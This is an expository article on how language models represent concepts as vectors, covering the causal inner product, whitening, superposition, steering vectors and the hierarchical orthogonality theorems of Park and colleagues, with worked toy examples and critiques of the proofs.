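# Hierarchical orthogonality of concept representations and separable control variables in neural networks

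## Directions, subspaces and inner products inside a network

Hierarchical orthogonality is a claim about how neural networks, and language models in particular, store related concepts. A network stores information about an input as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The claim is that the vector for a broad concept such as animal is orthogonal (at a right angle) to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower concept such as mammal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived this property mathematically and tested it on two families of language models. The property is part of a wider idea that a useful internal representation keeps independent variables in mutually orthogonal components. If this idea holds, an engineer could change one variable in a network, such as the language of the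 answer or the position of an object in a predicted video, without disturbing the rest.

### From text to probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Most current language models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, the network holds a vector of d numbers called an activation, where d is usually in the thousands. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum across layers the residual stream.

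At the top of the stack the model compares the final activation with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Write λ(x) for the final activation on the text x, and γ(y) for the stored vector of the token y, which is its unembedding vector. The dot product λ(x)·γ(y), the sum of the products of matching entries, is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

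P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)),

where the constant of proportionality makes the probabilities sum to one. It follows that the logarithm of the odds between two tokens y and y′ is λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y′)). Whatever makes "queen" more probable than "king" therefore acts through the difference between their two unembedding vectors.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it the form that most later work uses. Each feature of the input has a direction, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The features may be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. One argument for the hypothesis is that a layer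 mostly computes weighted sums, so a later layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "linear", each with its own tool.

In the oldest reading, a concept's direction is a difference between word vectors. If gender has a direction, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" should be parallel to "woman" minus "man". This works unevenly in practice. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one test of such analogies and below 30 per cent on a larger one.

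A second reading defines linearity by measurement. A concept counts as linear if a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations, can recover it. The result can depend heavily on how one defines the concept. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers probed a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When they relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", probes reached 99 per cent.

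The remaining reading is about intervention, in which one adds a vector, called a steering vector, to the activations to change the network's behaviour. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual method. To steer towards truthfulness, one averages the activations on several true statements and subtracts the average on similar false ones.

These tools may find different vectors. If French text in the training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could pick up some information about language, whereas the difference between "queen" and "king" would not. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about steering vectors, which can capture other factors that co-occur with the target in the example texts. Park and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions,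 the readings are compatible at the final layer. Lee and colleagues caution that such proofs use the softmax formula, and so do not extend to the intermediate layers, where much of the probing and steering is done.

The hypothesis also has a strong form (all features are directions) and a weak form (some are). Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong form. The weak form is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one model is weak evidence that other concepts or models have one.

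### Angles depend on an inner product

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. The dot product divided by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). For (3, 4) and (1, 0), the dot product is 3, the lengths are 5 and 1, and the cosine is 0.6. The projection of (3, 4) onto the direction (1, 0) is (3, 0), and the remainder (0, 4) is orthogonal to that direction. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen vectors, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every vector in one is orthogonal to every vector in the other.

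All of this assumes a coordinate system, and a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. For example, a toy model might have d = 2 and four tokens, the English and French words for king and queen. Its final activation on some text is (2, 1).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Vector after the change | Logit after the change | Probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 3.2% |
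| queen | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 23.7% |
| roi | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 8.7% |
| reine | (1, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | 3 | 64.4% |

In the original coordinates, the step from masculine to feminine is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (0, 1), so the two concepts are orthogonal. We can replace every unembedding vector (a, b) by (a + b, b) and every activation (p, q) by (p, q − p). The activation (2, 1), for example, becomes (2, −1). Each logit stays the same because p(a + b) + (q − p)b = pa + qb, so the probabilities do not change either. But the step from English to French is now (1, 1), while the gender step is still (1, 0), so the angle between them is 45 degrees and their cosine is 0.71.

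The same trick works in any number of dimensions. Applying an invertible matrix to the unembedding vectors and the inverse of its transpose to the activations leaves every dot product between them unchanged. Park and colleagues (2023) point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not determine a unique set of coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested a version of this on two small image classifiers by applying an invertible matrix to the hidden activations and its inverse to the weights applied to them. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. Because the networks are small and Cain chose the matrices, these figures illustrate the algebra but do not estimate how distorted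 the cosines in a real language model are.

Defining angles requires choosing an inner product, a rule that generalizes the dot product. Every inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity. In the changed coordinates of the toy model, the inner product u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂ makes gender and language orthogonal again. But for any two directions that are not parallel, some inner product makes them orthogonal, so a claim of orthogonality is informative only if there is an independent reason for choosing that inner product. The causal inner product is one attempt to provide such a reason. It is chosen so that concepts that can be varied independently of each other are orthogonal.

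The choice also affects control. Suppose we want to make the output more feminine without changing its language. In the original coordinates, adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the probability of a feminine word from 88 to 95 per cent and leaves the probability of a French word at 73 per cent. In the changed coordinates, the same intervention is (1, −1). Adding the difference between "queen" and "king", which is still (1, 0), would also raise the probability of a French word from 73 to 88 per cent.

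Steering vectors and probe weights are different kinds of vector and should not be treated as one, although a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the two transform in opposite ways under a change of coordinates. They prove that converting one kind into the other in a coordinate-independent way requires an inner product. The dot product between a probe and a steering vector, however, has the same value in all coordinates. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the consequence with two features, cat and happy, whose directions are not orthogonal. Linear probes still read both features perfectly, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction.

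Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network has one particular set of weights and that the angles in it are facts about that network. But they argue that a more general claim requires showing that the angles stay stable across training runs, which researchers rarely do. They also note that the freedom to change coordinates differs between parts of a transformer. The coordinates of queries and keys, the vectors that attention layers compare, can be changed without affecting the residual stream, so this particular freedom is not a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

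### More directions than dimensions

Even once an inner product is fixed, a small cosine is not remarkable by itself, because almost any two unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Suppose two random vectors have every entry equal to +1/√d or −1/√d, so that both have length 1. Their cosine is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d with equal chance. These terms mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and variance d × 1/d² = 1/d, so a typical cosine has size about 1/√d. That is 0.71 for d = 2 but 0.022 for d = 2048, which puts the two vectors within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. This typical size is the baseline for judging any measured cosine between two concept vectors.

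A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but lecture notes from the University of Washington prove that the number of almost orthogonal vectors, whose pairwise cosines are small, can grow exponentially with d. The proof bounds the chance that a random pair has a large cosine and sums this chance over all pairs. With d = 2048 and a tolerance of 0.2, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance for one pair at about 3 in 10¹⁸. The sum stays below 1 even for more than 700 million vectors, so some set of that size must have every pairwise cosine within the tolerance.

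Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly, and named this superposition. It helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. They trained one toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones along orthogonal directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, along directions that formed a regular pentagon. They stress that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

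This arrangement makes the features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that if two neighbouring features both have the value 1, projecting the activation onto either direction gives 1.31. Steering by one unit along a feature's direction also raises the readings of its two neighbours by 0.31 and lowers those of the other two features by 0.81.

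A nonlinear step can filter out much of this interference when few features are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which two sparse features share one dimension. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare enough, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Linear probes can also read features in superposition, but they need more width. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, a width proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read every feature to within a fixed error, and that the width cannot be much smaller. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. However, once features outnumber dimensions, no choice of probes or inner product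 makes every cross term zero, so the error cannot vanish for every feature.

Much work on steering rests on the hope that orthogonal concept directions prevent unintended interference, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes as the ideal case. A separable control variable is one that an intervention can set without changing the other quantities of interest. Gender was separable in the toy model with four tokens, given the right steering vector, but no feature was separable in the pentagon. The same question arises for a trained network, where it is unclear whether an intervention can change one variable without changing the others.

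## Independent concepts and the inner product that makes them orthogonal

To test whether a network represents two variables separately, we need a definition of "variable" that does not depend on the network's vectors. Park and colleagues (2023) define a concept as a latent (unobserved) variable that depends on the context and affects the output. They consider only binary concepts and order the two values of each, so that male⇒female is 0 for "king" and 1 for "queen". They also assume that the value of each concept can be read from the output word. Each concept then has counterfactual pairs, such as "man" and "woman", whose words differ only in that concept.

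Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values has a well-defined output. Gender and output language meet this condition, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian do not, since no output can be French and Russian at once.

### Separability, independence and orthogonality

Two concepts can be causally separable without being statistically independent, because separability depends on which combinations are possible and not on how often they occur. Suppose these four words appear in a text in the proportions 40 per cent "king", 20 per cent "queen", 30 per cent "roi" and 10 per cent "reine". Then 67 per cent of the English words are masculine, compared with 75 per cent of the French ones. Gender and language are correlated in this text, but they are still separable because all four words exist.

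The definition of separability mentions neither vectors nor an inner product, so connecting it to orthogonality takes a further argument.

Many concepts do not fit the definition neatly. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs should help, because a pair such as "man" and "woman" shares the gender contrast with "king" and "queen" but not the other two contrasts. However, suitable pairs can be scarce. Park and colleagues used 63 pairs for singular and plural nouns, but only 11 for male⇒female and 4 for pronouns and their possessives. One reason is that each word must be a single token. The language model LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has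 no unembedding vector for the whole word.

Truthfulness is even harder to define with a pair of words, because the falsehood of "The earth is flat" isn't in any single word. Nguyen and Leng instead define a binary concept as a unit vector in an abstract space and estimate it from the differences between activations on contrasting prompts. This method can handle truthfulness, but it no longer uses the counterfactual words, which were the independent standard for deciding which concepts should be orthogonal.

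### From separable concepts to an inner product

The argument of Park and colleagues mixes definitions, theorems and an estimate, and these support different conclusions.

On the output side, a vector u represents the concept W if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of u. The first theorem follows from the softmax formula. If u represents gender, the log odds of "queen" over "king" are a positive multiple of λ·u, where λ is the final activation, so u works as a linear probe for gender.

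On the context side, a vector s is defined to represent W if adding any positive multiple of s to the final activation raises the probability that W = 1 and leaves the probability of every concept separable from W unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the second requirement causal selectivity. The definition describes an ideal steering vector, which a given network may not contain.

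A lemma relates the two kinds of vector. Let u and s be the output and context vectors of gender, and let v be the output vector of language. The log odds of "roi" over "king" are a positive multiple of λ·v, so adding s to λ changes them by the same multiple of s·v. Since gender and language are separable, this change must be zero, so s·v = 0. Adding s does raise the log odds of "queen" over "king", so s·u is positive. Steering along s therefore changes gender without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". The lemma covers only the relative odds within such pairs, so the total probability of French words can still change.

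The product s·v pairs a context vector with an output vector, so defining an angle between two output vectors requires a different product. Park and colleagues use a causal inner product, which is an inner product uᵀMv that equals zero whenever u and v are the output vectors of causally separable concepts. They thus stipulate that separable concepts are orthogonal rather than deriving it from training. It remains an open question whether a single matrix M can satisfy all these conditions at once. No exact causal inner product exists if a model represents more than d mutually separable concepts in this way, because that many directions cannot all be orthogonal in d dimensions.

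If a causal inner product exists, a second theorem shows that it converts output vectors into context vectors, so Mu points in the same direction as s. Mu has a positive dot product with u and a zero dot product with the output vector of every concept separable from W. The lemma places the same conditions on s, and only one direction can satisfy them if the output vectors involved form a basis of the space. This requires d − 1 concepts that are each separable from W. Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts in a version of LLaMA-2 where d is 4,096.

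The theorem is useful because pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to write. Given M, a researcher can build a steering vector from pairs of words instead.

### The whitening estimate

Finding M directly would require the output vectors of a very large number of concepts, so Park and colleagues assume that if we pick a word uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its projections on the context vectors of two separable concepts are independent. For example, knowing that the word is French should barely help predict whether it is masculine. The proof only needs the projections to be uncorrelated. Since the assumption is about words in the vocabulary list, gender and language can still be correlated in running text.

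A third theorem then relates M to the covariance matrix Cov(γ) of the unembedding vectors. Suppose that d mutually separable concepts have output vectors that form a basis, and let G be the matrix with these vectors as columns, scaled to length 1 under the causal inner product. Then

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The theorem does not determine D. A symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and the right angles impose only d(d − 1)/2 conditions, which leaves d numbers open. Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing them. They set D equal to the identity, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

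The remaining freedom is to rescale each of the d concept vectors separately. Rescaling keeps these vectors orthogonal but can change the angles between mixtures of them. If a and b are orthogonal and equally long, then a + b and a − b are also orthogonal. Doubling the length of b changes the cosine between a + b and a − b to −0.6. The angle between two such mixtures therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, which is a convention.

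In practice researchers transform the vectors and then use the ordinary dot product:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2)(γ(y) − E[γ]), ℓ(x) = Cov(γ)^(1/2)λ(x),

where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector. The first formula is a whitening, meaning that the new vectors g(y) have mean zero and identity covariance. The dot product ℓ(x)·g(y) differs from the original logit only by an amount that is the same for every token, so the probabilities do not change. In the new coordinates a concept's output vector and context vector point in the same direction. Subtracting the mean makes no difference to a contrast such as male⇒female. It matters in the later paper by Park and colleagues, which extends the method to hierarchies and represents single concepts such as animal, because it brings the projections of unrelated words close to zero.

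The four-token toy model shows how the estimate works. After the change of coordinates, "king" was (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). The covariance matrix of these four vectors has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse, with rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), is four times the inner product that restored the right angle. Multiplying the gender vector (1, 0) by this inverse gives (4, −4), a multiple of the correct steering vector (1, −1). The result is the same in any other coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors.

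The estimate is exact here because the vocabulary is balanced. If the vocabulary also contained a second masculine English word with the same vector as "king", whitening would give gender and language a cosine of −0.17. Steering towards feminine words would then lower the log odds of French a sixth as fast as it raised the log odds of feminine words.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the estimate on the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. They took 22 of their 27 concepts from a standard set of word analogies, and added four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and rare synonyms. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the paired words. They checked whether each pair's difference aligned with the average of the others better than differences between random pairs did. This held for every concept except thing⇒part (for example, "bus" and "seats").

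Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product. The exceptions included overlaps among the ten verb-form concepts and among the four language pairs. Capitalization also overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, possibly because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, whereas German capitalizes all nouns.

The ordinary dot product did almost as well in LLaMA-2. Its clearest failure was the contrast between common and rare words, which overlapped with many concepts that should be separable from it. In a second model, Gemma-2B, the whitened dot product still reflected the meaning of the concepts, but the ordinary one did not. The Gemma-2B comparison is better evidence for the choice of inner product than the LLaMA-2 result.

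For the steering test, Park and colleagues used 15 prompts that the model would complete with "king". Adding the context vector for male⇒female raised the log odds of "queen" over "king" and hardly changed the log odds of "King" over "king". With enough steering, the most likely continuation of "Long live the" became "queen", and that of "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" became "woman".

The log-odds part of this test adds little to the measured inner products. At the final layer, adding a vector s changes the log odds between two words by the dot product of s with the difference between their unembedding vectors, whatever the prompt. As a check on their assumption, Park and colleagues also report that the projections of the vocabulary on the context vectors of separable concepts are uncorrelated. But under the whitening estimate, this correlation equals the causal inner product of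 the two concepts, so the check repeats the earlier measurement. All of these tests concern the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future work.

### Why training might produce this geometry

The training objective does not favour any inner product, so it is surprising that the ordinary dot product works as well as it does in LLaMA-2. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of text, in which the next token depends on m binary concepts. A prompt fixes the values of some concepts, and the network learns the probabilities of the others. A graph records which concepts depend directly on each other.

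The model assumes that every combination of concept values has its own token. This is a strong restriction, since m concepts need 2ᵐ tokens and LLaMA-2's 32,000-token vocabulary would have room for only 14 concepts. The main proofs also assume that the training data include every possible combination of known and unknown values.

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why concept representations are linear. The first applies when a concept's log odds are the same in every context that does not determine the concept's value, as happens if the concepts are independent. Each log odds is a dot product between a context vector and a difference of output vectors. If these dot products are equal across all such contexts, the differences must be parallel, at least within the subspace that those context vectors span.

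The second reason is gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. When a prompt fixes a concept, every token with the wrong value should have probability zero. The softmax can bring these probabilities close to zero only if some dot products grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified part of the training problem where the context vectors are fixed, this growth makes all the output differences for one concept converge to a single direction. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start out orthogonal to each other and equal in length, the context differences converge to that direction too.

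Suppose two concepts are separated in the graph, so that knowing one does not change the odds of the other, and the network has learned the relevant probabilities correctly. Then the output difference for one concept has a zero dot product with the context difference for the other. If the output and context vectors of each concept also point the same way, the two output differences are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. This result assumes statistical independence, which is stricter than causal separability.

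In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, both within and between the two kinds of vector. The vectors of different concepts were nearly orthogonal, even when the concepts depended on each other in the graph, which the theorem does not predict. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors become long because this pushes some probabilities to zero, while the dot products between different concepts stay small, so the cosines are small. If so, orthogonal directions in a trained network are weak evidence that the concepts are independent.

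Jiang and colleagues also compared translated passages in LLaMA-2. The difference between the activations for two languages aligned better with the output vector for that language pair than with the output vectors for unrelated concepts, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations. They acknowledge that their conditions for orthogonality can fail in real models, and they do not explain why the ordinary dot product works poorly in Gemma-2B.

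### Eight languages in three models

Languages are a demanding test because they are related and share vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma et al., 2026) applied the whitening estimate to English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It took all 28 contrasts between pairs of these languages, added three non-linguistic concepts such as male⇒female, and measured the inner products in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

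Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common, such as English⇒French and German⇒Spanish, were nearly orthogonal. The paper presents the inner products as heatmaps without a numerical summary, so it is hard to say how close to orthogonal they were. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, and they focus on the pairs that deviate from it.

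Some deviations follow from how the contrasts are built. Even if all eight languages had equally long and mutually orthogonal vectors, two contrasts that share a language, such as English⇒French and French⇒German, would have a cosine of absolute value 0.5. This applies to 168 of the 378 pairs of contrasts. The other 210 are more informative, although strictly speaking causal separability implies nothing about them either, because a word cannot be French and Spanish at once, so the two contrasts cannot vary freely.

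Marinov and colleagues found that the remaining overlaps matched known similarities between languages. Contrasts involving German overlapped with capitalization, as in LLaMA-2. The direction for a related language pair, Italian⇒Portuguese, partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male⇒female direction did not. A monitor for one pair of languages could therefore also respond to another pair.

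The steering results were weaker than the geometric ones. Adding a concept's context vector shifted the log odds of the target words in the expected direction in all three models, but the size of the shift varied between language pairs. Control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on the prompt and on how the model split words into tokens. The study covers only languages from two European families, all written in the Latin alphabet, and its word pairs are translations, which may differ in more than language.

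## Hierarchical orthogonality: the theorem and its test on WordNet

The definitions so far work for contrasts with paired words, such as "king" and "queen", but no word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". In their paper on hierarchies, Park and colleagues therefore describe a concept by the set of tokens that have it. Mammal falls under animal in the sense that every token in the mammal set is also in the animal set. The geometry follows from what adding a concept's vector should and should not change.

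### Concepts as sets of tokens

For an attribute w, such as animal, let Y(w) be the set of tokens that have it. An attribute z is subordinate to w, written z ≺ w, if Y(z) is contained in Y(w). Mammal is subordinate to animal because every mammal word is also an animal word. The definition depends only on word lists, so an ambiguous word such as "crane" belongs to both the set of bird words and the set of machine words.

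Park and colleagues use two kinds of binary concept. A feature indicates whether the output has an attribute (animal or not animal), and a contrast compares two attributes (mammal⇒bird). A contrast is subordinate to another concept if both of its attributes fall under the same value of that concept. For example, dog⇒cat is subordinate to the feature mammal, but dog⇒eagle is not subordinate to bird⇒mammal, because a dog is a mammal and an eagle is a bird.

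Hierarchies also require a stricter definition of a linear representation. The earlier definition requires only that moving along a concept's direction leave causally separable concepts unchanged. Animal and mammal⇒bird are not causally separable, since no word is both a bird and a non-animal. Under the earlier definition, an "animal" direction could therefore also make mammals more likely relative to birds. The new definition prevents this by requiring that subordinate concepts stay unchanged too. For contrasts such as male⇒female, which have no subordinate concepts, the two definitions agree.

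"Unchanged" here refers to relative probabilities. Making the output more likely to be an animal should make both mammals and birds more likely, but should not change the ratio of their probabilities.

### Every animal word has the same projection

The stricter definition leads to Theorem 4 in the paper. Suppose a vector u of length 1 represents the feature animal. The contrast between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to animal, so adding u must leave their relative odds unchanged. Adding u changes their log odds by u·(g(dog) − g(cat)), where g(y) is the whitened unembedding vector of the token y. This must be zero, so "dog" and "cat" have the same projection on u. The same reasoning applies to any two words that are not animals, such as "oak" and "hammer". Adding u must also raise the odds of an animal word relative to any non-animal word, so animal words have the larger projection.

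The whole vocabulary thus has only two projections on u. Subtracting a constant vector from every unembedding vector does not affect the probabilities, so we can set the smaller projection to zero:

u·g(y) = b if y is in Y(animal), and u·g(y) = 0 otherwise, with b > 0.

A single choice of origin can do this for d features at once, provided that their directions are linearly independent.

The number b gives the concept a natural length. Park and colleagues define the vector representation of an attribute w as ℓ_w = bu, so that ℓ_w·g(y) = ‖ℓ_w‖² for every word with the attribute. Projecting any animal word onto the animal direction therefore gives exactly ℓ_animal. Because the lengths are fixed, ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal represents the contrast mammal⇒bird. With directions alone, the difference would depend on arbitrary choices of length.

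No real model is likely to satisfy this theorem exactly. In Gemma-2B, a vector with 2,048 entries would have to meet a separate condition for each of 256,000 tokens. Park and colleagues expect the projections in a trained model to scatter around b and 0, with a spread that is small compared to b.

### Right angles between levels

Theorem 8 states the orthogonality relations that give the property its name. It assumes that all the vector representations involved exist.

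| Part | Orthogonal vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | ℓ_w and ℓ_z − ℓ_w, for z ≺ w | animal; mammal − animal |
| (b) | ℓ_w and ℓ_z₁ − ℓ_z₀, for z₀ and z₁ under w | animal; bird − mammal |
| (c) | ℓ_w₁ − ℓ_w₀ and ℓ_z₁ − ℓ_z₀, for z₀ and z₁ under w₁ | animal − plant; bird − mammal |
| (d) | ℓ_w₁ − ℓ_w₀ and ℓ_w₂ − ℓ_w₁, for w₂ ≺ w₁ ≺ w₀ | mammal − animal; dog − mammal |

The proof of (a) starts with the dot products between ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal and the tokens. By Theorem 4 there are three possible values:

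- ‖ℓ_mammal‖² − ‖ℓ_animal‖² for mammals,
- −‖ℓ_animal‖² for other animals,
- 0 for everything else.

Adding this difference to an activation changes the odds between mammals and other animals, but not the odds within either group. Park and colleagues conclude that the difference represents the contrast between non-mammal animals and mammals. This contrast is subordinate to animal, so adding ℓ_animal must not change it. They argue that it would change if ℓ_animal and the difference were not orthogonal, so the two must be orthogonal.

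The other parts follow from (a). For (b), we subtract the statement for mammal from the statement for bird. For (c), we also use the fact that no mammal or bird is a plant, so mammal⇒bird is subordinate to the feature plant (under "not plant") and must be orthogonal to ℓ_plant as well. For (d), part (a) implies that the squared length of ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is ‖ℓ_mammal‖² − ‖ℓ_animal‖², and the same holds for the other nested pairs. The squared lengths of the steps from animal to mammal and from mammal to dog therefore add up to the squared length of the step from animal to dog, so the first two steps are perpendicular by the converse of Pythagoras' theorem.

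We can now write the vector for dog as a sum of mutually orthogonal parts:

ℓ_dog = ℓ_animal + (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) + (ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal).

Narrower concepts have longer vectors, and the cosine between a parent's vector and its child's is ‖ℓ_parent‖/‖ℓ_child‖. This is always positive, so the two vectors are never orthogonal. A reader commenting on the blog post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* was confused because mammal is clearly not orthogonal to animal in one of the paper's plots. The theorem predicts this, since only the difference between the two vectors is orthogonal to animal.

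Park and colleagues draw a lesson for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into interpretable features. Separate features for animal, mammal and bird would overlap heavily and could be hard to tell apart, while features for animal and the differences mammal − animal and bird − animal would overlap less.

### What the proof takes for granted

Much of the theorem's content is already in the definition of a representation. A vector counts as a representation of animal only if adding it leaves the odds between mammals and birds unchanged, and the theorem restates this requirement in terms of angles. It gives no reason to expect that a trained model contains such vectors. Park and colleagues say that they study the structure of linear representations if they exist, and do not try to explain why they would.

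The last step in the proof of (a) also needs more than the causal inner product that Park and colleagues defined in 2023, which guarantees orthogonality only for causally separable concepts. Animal and the contrast between mammals and other animals are not causally separable, so the proof extends this guarantee to subordinate concepts.

This extension does not follow from Theorem 4, and a three-word vocabulary gives a counterexample. Let "dog" be (1, 0.75), "sparrow" (1, −0.5) and "oak" (0, 0), with ℓ_animal = (1, 0) and ℓ_mammal = (0.5, 1). The dot product of ℓ_animal with each animal word is 1, which is its squared length. The dot product of ℓ_mammal is 1.25 with "dog", which is also its squared length, and 0 with the other two words. Both vectors therefore satisfy Theorem 4, and adding ℓ_animal leaves the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" unchanged. But ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is (−0.5, 1),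 and its dot product with ℓ_animal is −0.5, so the two are not orthogonal.

The original definition does not exclude this case, because two causally separable concepts need at least four words. A different inner product would restore the right angle. So the theorem holds for inner products that make subordinate concepts orthogonal in the same way as separable ones. Experiments have to determine whether the whitening estimate gives such an inner product in a real model.

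### Separation in one direction only

The following example in three dimensions satisfies both theorems. Let ℓ_animal = (1, 0, 0), ℓ_mammal = (1, 1, 0) and ℓ_bird = (1, 0, 1). The vocabulary is "dog", "sparrow" and "oak". Three words are too few to determine these vectors uniquely, but the vectors meet all the conditions of Theorem 4. For example, ℓ_mammal has squared length 2, and its dot products with the three words are 2, 0 and 0.

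| | Vector | Start | After adding ℓ_animal | After adding ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | 33% | 42% | 67% |
| sparrow | (1, −1, 1) | 33% | 42% | 9% |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 33% | 16% | 24% |
| P(animal) | | 67% | 84% | 76% |

The dot product of ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal is 1 and their cosine is 0.71, so the child is at 45 degrees to its parent. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to ℓ_animal.

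When the activation is zero, all three words are equally likely. Adding ℓ_animal raises the logits of "dog" and "sparrow" by 1 each. The probability of an animal word rises from 67 to 84 per cent, while the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" stay even. We can therefore change the parent without changing the contrast between its children.

The reverse does not hold. Adding ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal raises the logit of "dog" by 1 and lowers that of "sparrow" by 1. This shifts the odds towards "dog" as intended, but also raises the probability of an animal word from 67 to 76 per cent. The side effect depends on the context. If the starting probabilities were 10 per cent for "dog", 60 for "sparrow" and 30 for "oak", the same vector would lower the probability of an animal word from 70 to 62 per cent.

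No other fixed vector would solve the problem. In a context where "sparrow" has almost no probability, keeping P(animal) constant means keeping the odds of "dog" against "oak" constant. In a context where "dog" has almost no probability, it means keeping the odds of "sparrow" against "oak" constant. A vector that leaves both odds unchanged also leaves the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" unchanged. The argument works for any category with at least two words in it and one outside, as long as such contexts occur. It does not contradict Theorem 8, because the definition requires only subordinate and causally separable concepts to stay unchanged, and animal is neither subordinate to nor causally separable from the contrast between mammals and other animals.

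*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the earlier steering tests, which measured logit differences rather than probabilities. The paper proposes dual steering, which takes the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's output probabilities, adds the concept's vector to it, and then finds an activation that produces the new average.

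In the three-word example, the average starts at (0.67, 0, 0). Adding half of ℓ_mammal − ℓ_bird moves it to (0.67, 0.5, −0.5). The only probabilities with this average are 58 per cent for "dog", 8 per cent for "sparrow" and 33 per cent for "oak", so the probability of an animal word stays at 67 per cent. Dual steering can do this because the vector it adds to the activation depends on the context.

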